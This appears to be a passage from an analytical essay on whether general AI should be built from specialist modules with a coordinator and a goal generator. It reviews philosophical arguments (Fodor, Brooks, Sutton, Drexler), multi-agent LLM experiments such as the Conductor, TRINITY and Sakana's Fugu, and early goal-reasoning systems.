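These are strong reasons to use specialists where they exist, but some supporters argue that general AI needs them. *Position* (2026) starts from David Wolpert and William Macready's 1997 no-free-lunch theorem, which implies that no single method does best on every conceivable problem. From this, the paper concludes that a system that splits up tasks and sends each piece to a suitable agent is a better route to AGI than enlarging one model.

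The theorem alone can't support that conclusion, because a coordinator and its specialists together are also a single method, which does no better than any other when averaged over every conceivable problem. *Position* limits its case to problems that matter to humans, but those problems have a lot in common, which would allow one general learner to do well on many of them. Both approaches would have to be tested to find out whether specialists beat a generalist on human work.

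*Organizing Intelligence* (2026) uses an economic model to examine what a team can gain. Each worker in the model has some skill at each task and a separate ability to coordinate. When no worker is good at both coding and writing, a team that gives each job to the right person has a combination of skills that none of its members has. But the gain depends on coordination, which the model treats as scarce. The paper also reports that OpenAI researchers who ran thousands of agents in parallel on open mathematical problems warn that training many agents together easily produces agents that work independently, without dividing up the labour.

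### What long chains of steps do to reliability

Dividing a job also creates more handovers, and each one can go wrong. Suppose every step succeeds 99% of the time and a single error ruins the whole job. The chance of completing 100 steps is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

Now suppose a checker catches and repairs 90% of the errors. The failure rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the chance of success becomes

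0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90

With a checker this good, jobs can be about ten times as long for the same reliability, but at 1,000 steps the chance of success is back down to 37%.

Both results assume that errors at different steps are independent, and that the checker is equally likely to catch every error and never spoils correct work. Real systems could easily do worse. A checker that is a copy of the model it checks may miss the same errors the model does. If it can't detect half the errors and repairs 90% of the rest, the chance of completing 100 steps is only about 58%.

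They could also do better, because errors may cluster. If one job in ten is so unfamiliar that each step fails 10% of the time, and the other nine go perfectly, the average step is still 99% reliable, but about 90% of the jobs succeed without any checker. Multiplying the steps' average reliabilities is therefore a poor substitute for measuring how errors spread among agents.

Another of Simon's examples shows when dividing a problem helps most. A safe has ten dials with 100 settings each. Trying combinations blindly would take about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks at the right setting, a burglar can solve the dials one at a time, in about 500 attempts. Similarly, splitting a job among modules is most useful when each piece can be checked before the whole is finished. Software tests often do this, but a business plan may look fine for months before anyone discovers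 which part was wrong.

### Fodor: any fact may turn out to matter

The philosopher Jerry Fodor accepted that perception is modular but denied that thinking is. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines appear to have different lengths because of the arrowheads at their ends, and they go on looking unequal after you have measured them. The visual system apparently can't use what you now know. Fodor called this informational encapsulation, meaning that a module works only with its inputs and its own private store of information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out Fodor's 1983 argument, which in simplified form runs:

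1. Anything a person knows may turn out to be relevant to whether some new belief is true.
2. How well the evidence supports a belief also depends on how the belief fits with everything else the person believes.
3. An encapsulated system has no access to most of that knowledge.
4. Modules are encapsulated.
5. Therefore, the system that forms beliefs is not a module.

Suppose milk sales at a corner shop have fallen. The price might be too high, the fridge might be faulty, or roadworks might have moved the bus stop where commuters used to wait. A coordinator that sends the question to an accounting module will get an answer about prices. To send it to a module with information about roadworks, the coordinator must already have identified roadworks as a possible cause, which is most of the difficulty in explaining the fall. If Fodor is right, the coordinator is the hardest part of the system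 to build, rather than a small addition to it.

Fodor later made a related objection to the view that the whole mind consists of specialists. Something has to send the output of each perceptual module to the right specialist, and this router can't itself be a specialist because it has to handle every subject. Clark Barrett replied that no router is needed if modules post their results in a shared workspace and each specialist processes only what matches its own template, as an enzyme binds only to certain molecules. This works for predictable matches, but when someone is going out to buy milk, a notice about roadworks will go unused unless some specialist already links roadworks to such trips.

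Carruthers rejects the fourth premise, holding that a module may use some outside information as long as it can't use all of it. This keeps the word "module" but gives up the narrow limits on information flow that were supposed to make an assembly easy to build. Richard Samuels makes the more useful point that a system can have access to all its stored information without searching all of it, just as a reader can use a library without opening every book, but it needs a good way to choose where to look.

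Fodor was very pessimistic about machines having that sense, and thought that the more widely a mental process draws on knowledge, the less anybody understands it. Language models have made that pessimism look excessive. A single model trained on text about almost everything can readily suggest that a moved bus stop might reduce milk sales, even though researchers understand only part of how it does so. This success doesn't support the case for modules, however, because the model connects buses and milk inside one large network. A system with such a model as its coordinator looks more like one general model with supporting modules than a set of specialized modules with a small coordinator. The model also still depends on the information it receives, so it can't take the roadworks into account if they happened after its training and no other module mentions them.

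Chang agrees with Fodor about where the difficulty lies, and argues that many failures blamed on language models are failures of coordination. They disagree about whether anyone can build the solution as a separate layer. Human psychology offers weak evidence against a separate layer. People who do well at one kind of demanding thinking tend to do well at others, which suggests that they rely on something general, but separate modules that shared some of their machinery would produce the same pattern.

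### Brooks and Goertzel on what the connections leave out

The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought designers were dividing the mind in the wrong places. Usually, perception produces a description of the world, reasoning makes a plan from it, and action carries out the plan. The parts can communicate only through descriptions, so something has to decide what a description should include. Brooks thought making that decision was a large part of intelligence, and that researchers had been doing it for their machines, for example by giving a planner a description of a scene as three blocks and a table. Systems divided this way would therefore seem more intelligent than they were.

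Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Representation*, proposed dividing a robot into activities instead, each handled by a layer that connects sensing directly to movement. In one robot, the first layer avoided obstacles, a second made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. Robots built on these principles ran without supervision in ordinary offices and had no central planner. Brooks allowed partial models of the world, but a later historical review, also titled *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes Brooks as rejecting explicit representations of goals. If this approach could reach general intelligence, a general AI would not need a separate task coordinator or goal generator.

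Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, conceded that a startling amount of intelligent activity needs no reasoning, but argued that a creature without concepts is limited in what it can do. A robot can avoid a chair by reacting to it, but it can't work out how many chairs an office will need next year by sensing the room it is in. Most of the thinking a general AI would have to do concerns things that are absent, abstract or in the future, so Kirsh's reply seems decisive against Brooks's approach as a complete route to general AI.

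Brooks's complaint that descriptions leave out details still applies directly to modern systems built from separate models. If a vision model describes a cracked cup only as "a cup on a table", the planning model gets no information about the crack. The planner can request more detail, but only if it detects that something may be missing. Engineers who build robots from separate vision, planning and movement models constantly have to deal with this problem.

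Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term AGI, worries that dividing a system into modules hides useful information inside each one. With limited computing power, any one method of thinking will often get stuck on a hard problem, and other methods can help only if they have access to its unfinished work. Goertzel calls this mutual help cognitive synergy. For example, when a logical reasoner faces thousands of possible next steps, a pattern-recognition component might be able to pick out the three worth trying. It can't do so if the reasoner returns only the word "failed". A general AI would therefore need parts that can intervene in each other's thinking, and a coordinator can't arrange this between modules that hide their internal work.

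In *Generative AI vs. AGI*, Goertzel (2023) puts a language model with a mathematics program attached in the same category as a language model on its own, provided that the language model does most of the thinking and coordinating. Goertzel argued that improving such systems step by step was not a practical route to human-level AI, though a language model could be a significant component of a system with a different design. Language models have improved greatly since 2023, which makes the argument against step-by-step improvement less convincing.

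Supporters of modules can also reply that modern modules can share unfinished work. A language model can pass its notes, a half-written program or a list of failed attempts to another model, which can continue from there. This allows some of the cooperation Goertzel wants, although anything the first model does not put into words may be lost. How much this loss matters depends on how often solving a hard problem requires information from inside another module. If that is rare, thinking is nearly decomposable in Simon's sense and occasional notes will be enough, but if it is constant, engineers will probably have to train the parts together.

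### Sutton and the rise of the single model

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton argues that AI researchers repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into their systems, which helped at first, but progress then levelled off. Simpler methods based on search and learning overtook those systems as computing became cheaper. Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In chess, the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Dividing a mind into seeing, speaking and reasoning is also a human idea about how minds work, so if Sutton is right, a system that learns its own organisation will eventually do better.

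Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that human design had only moved elsewhere. The leading image-recognition systems of the time were convolutional networks, whose designers had built in the fact that an object is the same wherever it appears in a picture. People also chose the networks and prepared the training data. He added that computing was becoming too expensive for Sutton's approach, and noted that a self-driving car's computers used about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain.

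Brooks is right that people still design learning systems, but later events favoured Sutton on the main point. In 2020 researchers at Google showed that a transformer, a type of network with much less built-in knowledge of images, could match or beat the best convolutional networks given enough training data. AI companies also kept increasing the computing power they used, despite the cost.

Sutton's argument is compatible with a division of labour that a system learns for itself. Many large language models are "mixtures of experts", in which a learned router sends each piece of text to a few of the many smaller networks inside the model. This specialisation gives little support to the two-part claim, because the experts and the router learn together instead of being assembled from existing systems.

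The 2023 forecast that combinations of specialists would outperform general-purpose systems in the near term is a good test of Sutton's view. Its supporters expected a single network trained on finished video essays to produce nonsense, whereas ChatGPT could already write the script, another program could provide the voice and a third could make the pictures. They made the same case for chess and mathematics, and added that specialists would be more efficient even if a generalist could eventually copy them.

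Single models have since taken over several of these jobs. ChatGPT's voice feature originally used three models, one to transcribe speech, one to write a reply and one to read it aloud. The middle model received only text, which left out the user's tone of voice. In May 2024 OpenAI introduced GPT-4o, one network trained on text, images and sound together, which could respond to speech in about a third of a second on average, down from several seconds with the three models. By 2025 Google's Veo 3 could generate short video clips with matching speech, though a full video essay still needed a script and editing.

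Mathematics followed a similar course. *Towards AGI via Specialized Intelligence* cites as evidence for modular design AlphaGeometry, which combines a language model with a program for logical deduction. In 2024, Google DeepMind used a later version of AlphaGeometry with another specialized system, AlphaProof, to reach silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A year later, a version of the company's general model, Gemini, reached gold-medal standard working in ordinary language.

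Specialized systems are still used, however. General models call search engines, calculators and programs that run code. *Towards AGI via Specialized Intelligence* quotes Sebastian Borgeaud, who led the initial training of Gemini 3, as saying the work was "building a system" rather than a model. AlphaFold, a specialized system that predicts the shapes of proteins, earned its creators a share of a Nobel Prize.

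The forecast was right that successful systems would combine parts, but its supporters expected a manager that might be less capable than its specialists. What emerged instead was a broadly capable model that uses narrow tools. Samuels had suggested a similar alternative to the fully modular mind, in which a few general problem-solvers share a library of specialised programs. A separate coordinator adds less to such a system because the general model can often select tools itself.

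### Drexler: broad capability without a shared goal

The arguments so far mainly concern the coordinator, but Eric Drexler's work casts doubt on the need for a goal generator. His argument starts from a weakness in the idea that enough specialists would add up to a general intelligence. *Emergence is Overrated* (2026) defends that idea by arguing that human intelligence consists mostly of narrow expertise, so an "archipelago" of specialised experts should count as general too. But people can also acquire new expertise, as they do when they change careers, whereas a fixed set of experts can't do a job that none of them covers.

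In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposes a collection of AI services that includes services for developing new ones. AI systems already perform tasks, such as translation, as services. Developing an AI system is also a set of tasks, including interpreting what people want, suggesting designs, building, testing and learning from users' complaints, so AI can come to automate development too. When no existing service can handle a request, the development services build one that can. The collection can therefore take on new kinds of work even though no single service is general. Drexler summarizes this in slides from the same year, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, as "Automated service development is general intelligence".

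In this arrangement, the system as a whole doesn't need a goal of its own. A translation service may need extensive knowledge of history, chemistry and human psychology, but its job ends when it has produced the translation. Some services coordinate others, and some may be agents with their own goals, but people supply the goals that the services work towards. Drexler also argues that a group of rational agents, each with its own goal, need not behave like one agent with one overall goal. If this is right, a general AI could do nearly all human mental work on request, and a goal generator would be optional.

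One objection is that customers won't always want to supply detailed goals. An investor might tell a system to make money and then leave it alone for a year. Choosing what to work on would then be most of the job, and a system that waited for requests would be no use. Even then, the system would need to choose only its tasks, since the investor has supplied the final aim.

Drexler's proposal also requires much more than adding two modules. A service that creates new services changes the set of modules, and so provides the learning that a fixed set lacks. In 2019 Drexler expected machines to automate narrow parts of AI development first, while fundamental innovations would depend on human insight for some time. Drexler therefore gives a good reason to doubt that generality requires a goal generator, but replaces it with an automated AI developer, which would itself have to be very capable.

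## What a task coordinator adds in controlled experiments

Drexler's proposal relies on services that build new services, but a system with a fixed set of modules also needs something to divide up its work. To measure how much a coordinator contributes, researchers have run many experiments that give the same problems to a single language-model agent and to a coordinated team. They have also begun to train coordinators instead of writing their instructions by hand. Coordinators clearly help with some tasks, but most of the gains are modest, and on unsuitable tasks a coordinator can halve a system's performance.

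### What a coordinator does, and how it goes wrong

Suppose an analyst asks how a merger would affect a company's profits. The coordinator splits the question into parts, such as the regulator's likely response, the two companies' past earnings and the cost of combining their staff. It assigns each part to a worker and chooses what that worker will see. A worker that reads everything is slow and expensive, but one that reads too little may miss something important. The coordinator then checks the answers, for example by comparing the earnings figures with official filings, and sends back any that look wrong. Finally, it combines the answers, which may mean deciding between an optimistic forecast and a pessimistic one.

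*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Mert Cemri and colleagues, 2025) describes 14 kinds of failure in three groups: poor specification of the task, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking. For example, an agent may repeat a finished step, withhold a fact another agent needs, or approve a program after checking only that it starts. People who sorted failures into these categories agreed closely, scoring 0.88 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

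All three groups of failures involve the coordinator's work, which suggests that better coordinators could prevent many of them. But the groups describe symptoms rather than causes. A worker may repeat a finished step because nobody told it the step was finished, or because it overlooked a clear message, and a better coordinator would help only in the first case.

### Comparing at equal cost

A team of agents usually produces far more text than one agent. This alone could raise its score, because a language model often does better with several attempts. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) illustrates the problem with results that Choi and colleagues obtained from 14 pairings of a model and a test. On average, a single attempt gave the right answer 67.0% of the time, and five agents that debated their answers reached 71.5%. Taking the most common of the five answers before the debate gave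 74.7%, so the extra attempts improved the result and the debate then made it worse.

*PACE* credits a team with a gain only over a single-agent method that uses at least as much computing. It rules out a gain if any single-agent method does as well with no more computing than the team. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applied this rule to nine published studies. Teams scored 4.2 points lower on average than a single agent given repeated attempts or a matched budget, and failed to come out ahead in 74% of comparisons. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so these figures don't show how often teams help in general. But comparing a team with a single attempt can be misleading, since 53 of 123 apparent gains disappeared when the single agent could make several attempts.

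Debate is expensive because the agents have to read each other's messages. Companies charge for tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. If K agents debate for T rounds and each reads the others' latest messages, the debate uses as many tokens as

KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

separate attempts, where r is the answer's share of the tokens in one attempt. Five agents debating for three rounds make 15 calls to the model, but in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own test the reading brought the cost to that of about 22 attempts.

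### When a team beats a single agent

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) examines when the benefits of coordination outweigh its overhead. The experiment, extended in 2026, covers 260 combinations of model, task set and team design, with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The tools and prompts stayed the same throughout.

The experiments compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In the independent design, three agents work separately and a program joins their answers without comparing them. In the centralised design, an orchestrator directs three workers and checks what they return. In the decentralised design, three agents debate as equals. The hybrid design has an orchestrator and also lets the workers message each other.

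| Task set | Single agent's success rate | Change with a central coordinator | Change with independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web research | 32% | 0% | −35% |
| Terminal commands | 34% | −19% | +2% |
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Software repair | 52% | −3% | −15% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 57% | −50% | −70% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −1% | −11% |

The changes are relative, so the central coordinator's +81% in finance is a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%. Debating teams did nearly as well there (+75%) and made small gains in web research (+9%) and office tasks (+6%). Across all task sets and team designs, using a team had an average effect close to zero.

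The agents' transcripts help to explain the two extremes. On a financial question, a single agent ran one search after another and covered too little of the topic. In a coordinated team, one worker studied regulation and news, another read company filings, a third examined operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings. But in Minecraft, a single agent made a wall by looking up the recipe, placing six blocks and crafting it. The team assigned one agent to research the recipe, a second to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and a third to do the crafting. The extra messages used up the budget and contributed nothing. Kim and colleagues rated the two task sets almost equally complex, at 0.41 and 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the important difference seems to be whether parts of a job can be done at the same time.

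The paper reports the same number of reasoning tokens for every design, about 4,800 per trial, but teams could take more steps than a single agent. The single agent could take at most 10, while three workers taking three steps in each of five rounds could take 45. Centralised teams averaged 28 turns, compared with 7 for the single agent. By the rule in *PACE*, this makes the teams' losses more convincing, because they lost despite the extra turns, but it makes the gain in finance less certain, because a single agent with more turns might have closed some of the gap.

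Those extra turns use more tokens. Centralised teams achieved about a third as many successes per token as a single agent, and hybrid teams about a fifth. Kim and colleagues also cite Anthropic's report that its multi-agent research system used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. Larger teams are even less efficient, because the number of turns grows faster than the number of agents. Their fitted curve predicts 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. They tested at most nine agents, so much larger teams, such as the roughly 10,000 agents that OpenAI ran on one mathematical problem in 2026, may behave differently.

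### How much checking and strong workers matter

Kim and colleagues estimated from the transcripts how much extra work errors caused as they passed through a team. Compared with a single agent, this error amplification was 17.2-fold among independent agents and 4.4-fold under a central coordinator. Independent agents could not catch each other's mistakes. A central coordinator compared the workers' reasoning before using it, and was especially good at noticing forgotten context. Such omissions occurred at a rate of 8.3% with a coordinator, compared with 16–25% for single agents.

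Across the six task sets, teams of independent agents failed 63% of the time and single agents 53%, so the teams failed about 1.2 times as often, not 17 times. The independent design was also unusually weak, because it lacked even the majority vote that worked well in Choi and colleagues' results. Centralised teams failed 54% of the time, so central checking prevented much of the damage from dividing the work, but on average only brought the team back to about the level of one agent.

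Some of the web-research tests mixed strong and weak models from the same company. When the smaller GPT-5 nano directed GPT-5 workers, the team solved 21% of the tasks, compared with 19% when GPT-5 directed GPT-5 nano workers. Putting the weaker model in charge also worked better with Claude models (42% against 37%) and Gemini models (23% against 18%). These differences are small for a set of 100 tasks, but they suggest that strong workers matter more than a strong coordinator. This mildly supports the two-part claim, which relies on excellent modules. Still, every mixed team did worse than a team made up entirely of the stronger model.

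### The 45% threshold and the limits of prediction

Kim and colleagues concluded that coordination stops paying once a single agent can solve about 45% of the tasks. The number comes from an equation they fitted to all 260 results, in which the benefit of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236P

Here P is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from the average. The expression falls to zero at P = 0.17, or a success rate of about 45%. This happens because a strong agent leaves few errors for a team to correct, while the team's communication overhead stays the same.

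The general trend is plausible, but the exact threshold is uncertain. The margin of error on 0.040 is wide enough to include zero and negative values, which would move the threshold. The 0.236 is statistically significant only if all 260 results are treated as independent. Allowing for similarities among results from the same task set raises its p-value from 0.004 to 0.105. The paper calls the fading of gains its most robust finding because another term, for the single agent's success rate, remains significant after this correction. But that term mainly shows that tasks that are easy for one agent are also easy for a team.

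The task sets also make it hard to separate an agent's ability from the structure of the work. Among the sets below the 45% threshold, only finance benefited much from a central coordinator. One of the sets above it was Minecraft crafting, where the steps have to happen in order anyway. The threshold did fit the results for 15 of 16 pairings of a model with either software repair or terminal commands, but each pairing involved only 20 tasks.

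The full equation has 20 parameters and explains about 37% of the variation in held-out results. A version with only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36%, so the detailed measurements of coordination add very little. The full equation picked the best design in 87% of held-out cases, but those cases came from the same six task sets.

Kim and colleagues then tried the equation on web research with three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash. It predicted that hybrid teams would do best with all three, with a 56% success rate. Their actual success rate was 39–44%, and a centralised or decentralised team did best with each model. Coordination still helped these models, with the best team raising success from 45% to 48% for GPT-5.2 and from 36% to 50% for Gemini 3.0 Pro. Coordinators can therefore still be useful with newer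 models, but researchers can't yet use this equation to choose the right one.

### What agents can learn from each other

A result from information theory helps to explain why teams often gain so little. Let Y be the right answer, S the information that every agent sees, X₁ to X_K the information that only one agent sees, and H the record of their conversation. *PACE* includes a proof that

if I(Y; X₁, …, X_K | S) = 0, then I(Y; H | S) = 0

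where I measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In other words, if the agents' private information has no bearing on the answer beyond what they all know, their conversation can't add any either. The proof concerns ideal reasoners. Real agents may benefit from a discussion because it makes them think for longer, but a single agent can think for longer too.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, used a similar argument to predict that one agent would match a team if both could generate the same number of thinking tokens. They tested three families of models on questions that require combining several facts, and single agents did as well as the teams or better. By the same argument, a team should catch up when a single agent makes poor use of the information it is given, or when the team gets more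 computing. However, *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) reports that a team only tied with a single agent in a test that gave the team two to three times the computing. With the same number of model calls, the team scored a statistically insignificant 1.5 points higher.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi identifies three conditions under which communication between agents can help: they hold different information, they have an outside check such as a program's tests, or they are different models that make different mistakes. The first condition matters most for the two-part claim, because separate modules for seeing, speaking and acting would hold different information.

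Sajjadi Mohammadabadi had five copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, choose among four candidates. The evidence that all five could see favoured the wrong candidate, but the private evidence divided among them favoured the right one. A single agent with all the evidence chose correctly 92.5% of the time and used 777 tokens. When the five agents debated with the evidence divided, they used 23,604 tokens and chose correctly 18.2% of the time, which is better than a vote without discussion (7.7%) but worse than guessing (25%). All five mentioned all their private evidence in only 6% of cases.

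A larger reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1 14B, did even worse in a brief follow-up. It got no answers right when the evidence was divided among agents, but a perfect score when one agent had all of it. Both models are weak by late-2026 standards, and stronger ones may share information much better. Even so, a system can evidently contain all the information it needs and still fail because its parts don't pass it on. A coordinator could fix this if it knew what to ask for, but knowing that is the difficulty Fodor raised.

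Discussion can also spread mistakes. Suppose that in each round a fraction *a* of the agents who are wrong switch to the right answer, and a fraction *b* of those who are right switch to a wrong one. The group then gets worse whenever its accuracy starts above

a / (a + b)

If *a* is 20% and *b* is 10%, this threshold is 67%. A group that starts with 40% of its agents right rises to 48% after one round, but a group that starts at 80% falls to 76%. This is only a rough model, because real agents' tendency to switch probably depends on how many others disagree with them. But it gives a second reason why a team helps less as its members improve. In another of Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's tests, on exam questions from many subjects, debating agents unanimously settled on a wrong answer 16.4% of the time, compared with 2.4% for five separate attempts.

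### The Conductor: learning to write instructions

When coordinators with fixed instructions perform poorly, the instructions may be part of the reason. The Japanese company Sakana AI trains its coordinators instead. *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues, 2025) describes one, a language model with 7 billion parameters that directs much larger models. The models it directed included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and several open models.

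The Conductor reads a problem and writes a plan of up to five steps. For each step, it names a worker model, writes that worker's subtask, and lists which earlier answers the worker may read. One problem was to count the sections of a list that contain every distinct value in the list. The Conductor assigned one model to devise an efficient method and another to program it in Python, with access to the first model's answer. Ordinary code then ran the steps in order and returned the last output.

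Nielsen and colleagues trained the Conductor by reinforcement learning, which means letting it try things and rewarding what works. It wrote 64 plans for each training question. A plan scored 0 if the code couldn't read it, 0.5 if it led to a wrong answer, and 1 if it led to the right one. The training method then compared each plan's reward, r, with the rewards of the whole group:

A = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

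Training made plans with a positive A more likely and plans with a negative A less likely. If 16 of the 64 plans led to the right answer and the other 48 to wrong ones, A would be about +1.7 for the successful plans and about −0.6 for the others. Training used 960 problems and two graphics processors, a small fraction of what it takes to train one of the workers.

By the end, the Conductor used one or two steps for simple factual questions and three or four for hard programming problems, often with separate planning and checking. In its best programming plans, Gemini and Claude worked out the approach before GPT-5 wrote the final code. These models evidently had complementary strengths, which is one condition under which a team can do better.

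The Conductor averaged 77.3% across seven tests when its workers could reason at full length, compared with 74.8% for GPT-5, the best single worker. The gains were much larger when Nielsen and colleagues limited the workers to short answers and minimal reasoning. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition with 30 questions, the Conductor scored 66.7% under these limits and the best single workers scored 46.7%. Without the limits, the scores were 93.3% and 90.8%. Much of the Conductor's benefit therefore seems to come from making the workers plan and check, which strong models now do by themselves when allowed to reason at length.

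The full-length comparison isn't at equal cost, because the Conductor uses about three calls per problem. The Conductor also did better in a stricter comparison on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Under the tighter limits, it scored 93.1% at 0.9 cents per question, while the best result from a vote over five attempts by one worker was 91.6% at 1.7 cents. Across the four main tests under those limits, the Conductor beat Mixture-of-Agents, an older method of combining models, by 10 points while using about a sixth of the tokens.

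A Conductor with 3 billion parameters learned to choose the same workers as the larger model but scored lower on programming. Nielsen and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger model's better instructions. Explaining a task well therefore seems to take more general ability than choosing the right specialist, and the modules were supposed to supply that ability.

### TRINITY: evolving a smaller coordinator

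In *TRINITY*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that a coordinator can work without writing any instructions. Their coordinator passes the conversation so far through a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, but discards the text that model produces. A small added network reads the model's internal state and chooses which other model to call next and which of three roles to give it. A thinker plans, a worker carries out a step, and a verifier accepts the answer or asks for changes. The process stops when a verifier accepts the answer or after a fixed number of turns.

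Xu and colleagues trained fewer than 20,000 of the system's parameters. Reinforcement learning worked badly because the only reward was right or wrong at the end of a long process, and each parameter had a tiny effect on it. They instead used an evolutionary method. It tries about 32 random variations of the current parameter values, tests each 16 times, and averages them into the next values, giving more weight to the more successful variations. The evolved coordinator scored 61.5% on a set of programming problems, while one of the same design trained by reinforcement learning scored 25.3%.

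With no limit on the length of the workers' answers, TRINITY scored 86.2% on these problems, compared with 83.8% for GPT-5. With a limit, it still outscored each worker used alone, even when that worker could write five times as much. Removing the roles lowered TRINITY's average over four tests from 70.4% to 67.0%.

On the same four tests and under similar limits, the Conductor averaged 72.4%, only two points more than TRINITY. A coordinator with almost no abilities of its own can therefore provide much of the benefit, but it does so by leaving the hardest part of coordination to its workers. When TRINITY calls a thinker, a model such as GPT-5 splits the problem into parts, so TRINITY still faces the dilemma Minsky's argument raises.

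### Fugu: a coordinator sold as a model

In mid-2026, Sakana AI launched Fugu, a commercial product built on these two papers. Fugu looks like one model to the customer, but it either answers directly or assembles a team from other companies' models. *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes a standard version based on TRINITY, which chooses workers quickly, and Fugu Ultra, which is slower and uses more workers.

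Most of the published scores for Fugu Ultra come from its maker, Sakana AI. Before the launch, the company's *Sakana Fugu* reported that it beat the best single model by 0.7 to 0.8 points on three tests of science and programming. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of difficult software repairs, it scored 54.2% against 53.4% for Claude Opus 4.6. The gap on that test was wider at launch, with 73.7% for Fugu Ultra and 69.2% for the newer Opus 4.8, as quoted in Build Fast with AI's *Fugu Ultra Review* (2026). According to Sakana AI's launch announcement, the other models' scores came from their own makers, so differences in testing conditions could account for part of the lead.

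Sakana AI's *Announcing Fugu-Ultra v1.1 and Claude Code interface for Fugu* reports that the updated version outperforms Anthropic's Fable 5, which was not among the models Fugu coordinated, in complex programming and reasoning. If a team of weaker models can beat a stronger one, adding a coordinator may improve performance as much as a new generation of models does. But the update also added newer models to the team, so its gains of up to 7.9 points over the previous version can't be attributed to the coordinator alone.

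Early users were less impressed. DataNorth's *Sakana AI launches Fugu and Fugu Ultra* reports that Ethan Mollick, a professor who regularly tests new models, found that Fugu Ultra took about 30 minutes on his usual programming tests and didn't match Fable 5. According to The Decoder, critics of the first version complained of heavy token use, slow answers and poor results. Customers pay $5 per million tokens they send and $30 per million they receive.

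Fugu also depends on Sakana AI to retrain its coordinators as new models appear. Adding a leading model takes about two weeks of training and evaluation. The modules are replaceable, consistent with the engineering case for specialists, but people still have to help the coordinator adapt to each replacement.

### Workers that could do the whole job

The Conductor and TRINITY come close to a fair test of the coordinator half of the claim, because they add a coordinator to existing models without changing them. But most of the workers are general language models. GPT-5 can attempt the whole of any problem that the Conductor gives it part of, and on most of the tests it does nearly as well alone as the Conductor does. A chess engine and a speech recogniser can't do each other's work. If a coordinator overlooks part of a job, a general worker may detect the omission and do that part anyway, but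 a narrow module would not.

Nielsen and colleagues call workers other than language models an unexplored extension, and give protein prediction and robot control as examples. Xu and colleagues point out that TRINITY can make plans that involve tools but can't carry them out. *Orchestra-o1* (2026) comes closer to the original idea of separate modules. Its coordinator breaks a job down by type of input, such as images or sound, creates specialised agents for perception and action, and runs them in parallel. The coordinator is still a language model, with 8 billion parameters in the trained version. *OrchBench* (2026) simulates the workers so that it can score a coordinator's plan separately from the workers' ability, but a simulation can't show how real modules would misinterpret the plan.

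People also supplied the goal in all of these experiments, usually with a way to score the result. The Conductor learned from 960 problems with known answers, and TRINITY from a score of right or wrong at the end of each attempt. A coordinator told only to run a shop well would have no such scores to learn from. It would first have to come up with an idea, such as selling breakfasts, and then might not find out for months whether it was a good one.

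## How machines have been made to generate their own goals

The goal generator would come up with ideas and pick the ones worth trying. Since the early 1990s, researchers have worked on programs that direct their own learning, and have gradually given them more of the work of choosing goals. In some systems, an expert specifies which goal suits which situation. In some recent ones, a language model invents a task, writes the code that defines it and judges whether it is interesting. But in all of them, people still supply the standard for preferring one goal to another.

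### Goal-driven autonomy

A conventional planning program receives a goal and searches for actions that will achieve it. If circumstances change, it may revise the plan, but it keeps the goal. *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation* (Molineaux, Klenk and Aha, 2010) introduced a framework for agents that can also change the goal. The agent predicts what it should observe after each step of its plan. When an observation doesn't match, the agent looks for an explanation, forms a goal that responds to it, and ranks this goal against any other pending goals. The planner then works on the highest-ranked goal.

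*Goal Reasoning* (Aha, 2018) describes an uncrewed underwater vehicle ordered to survey an area and return. During the mission, it detects engine noise that its plan did not predict. It attributes the noise to another vessel within range and carries on, because its rules attach no goal to that explanation. In other runs it also detects sonar pings and infers that the vessel is hostile and searching for it. A rule then generates a high-priority goal of retreating to a safe point. When the pings stop, the vehicle resumes its survey. It responded correctly in all 25 simulated runs and all six runs in Chesapeake Bay, although the other vessel was simulated in the bay runs too.

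Changing goals can be very useful when no operator is available. Aha's group also built a program to fly uncrewed aircraft alongside a human pilot. In 200 simulated battles against an older program that former fighter pilots had helped to design, it won 165 and lost 5. These battles compared two whole programs, so they don't isolate the effect of changing goals. A better test simplified one component at a time, for example by making the program notice no surprise except an incoming missile. The full version won at least 58% more often than any simplified version, so noticing a wider range of surprises probably helped.

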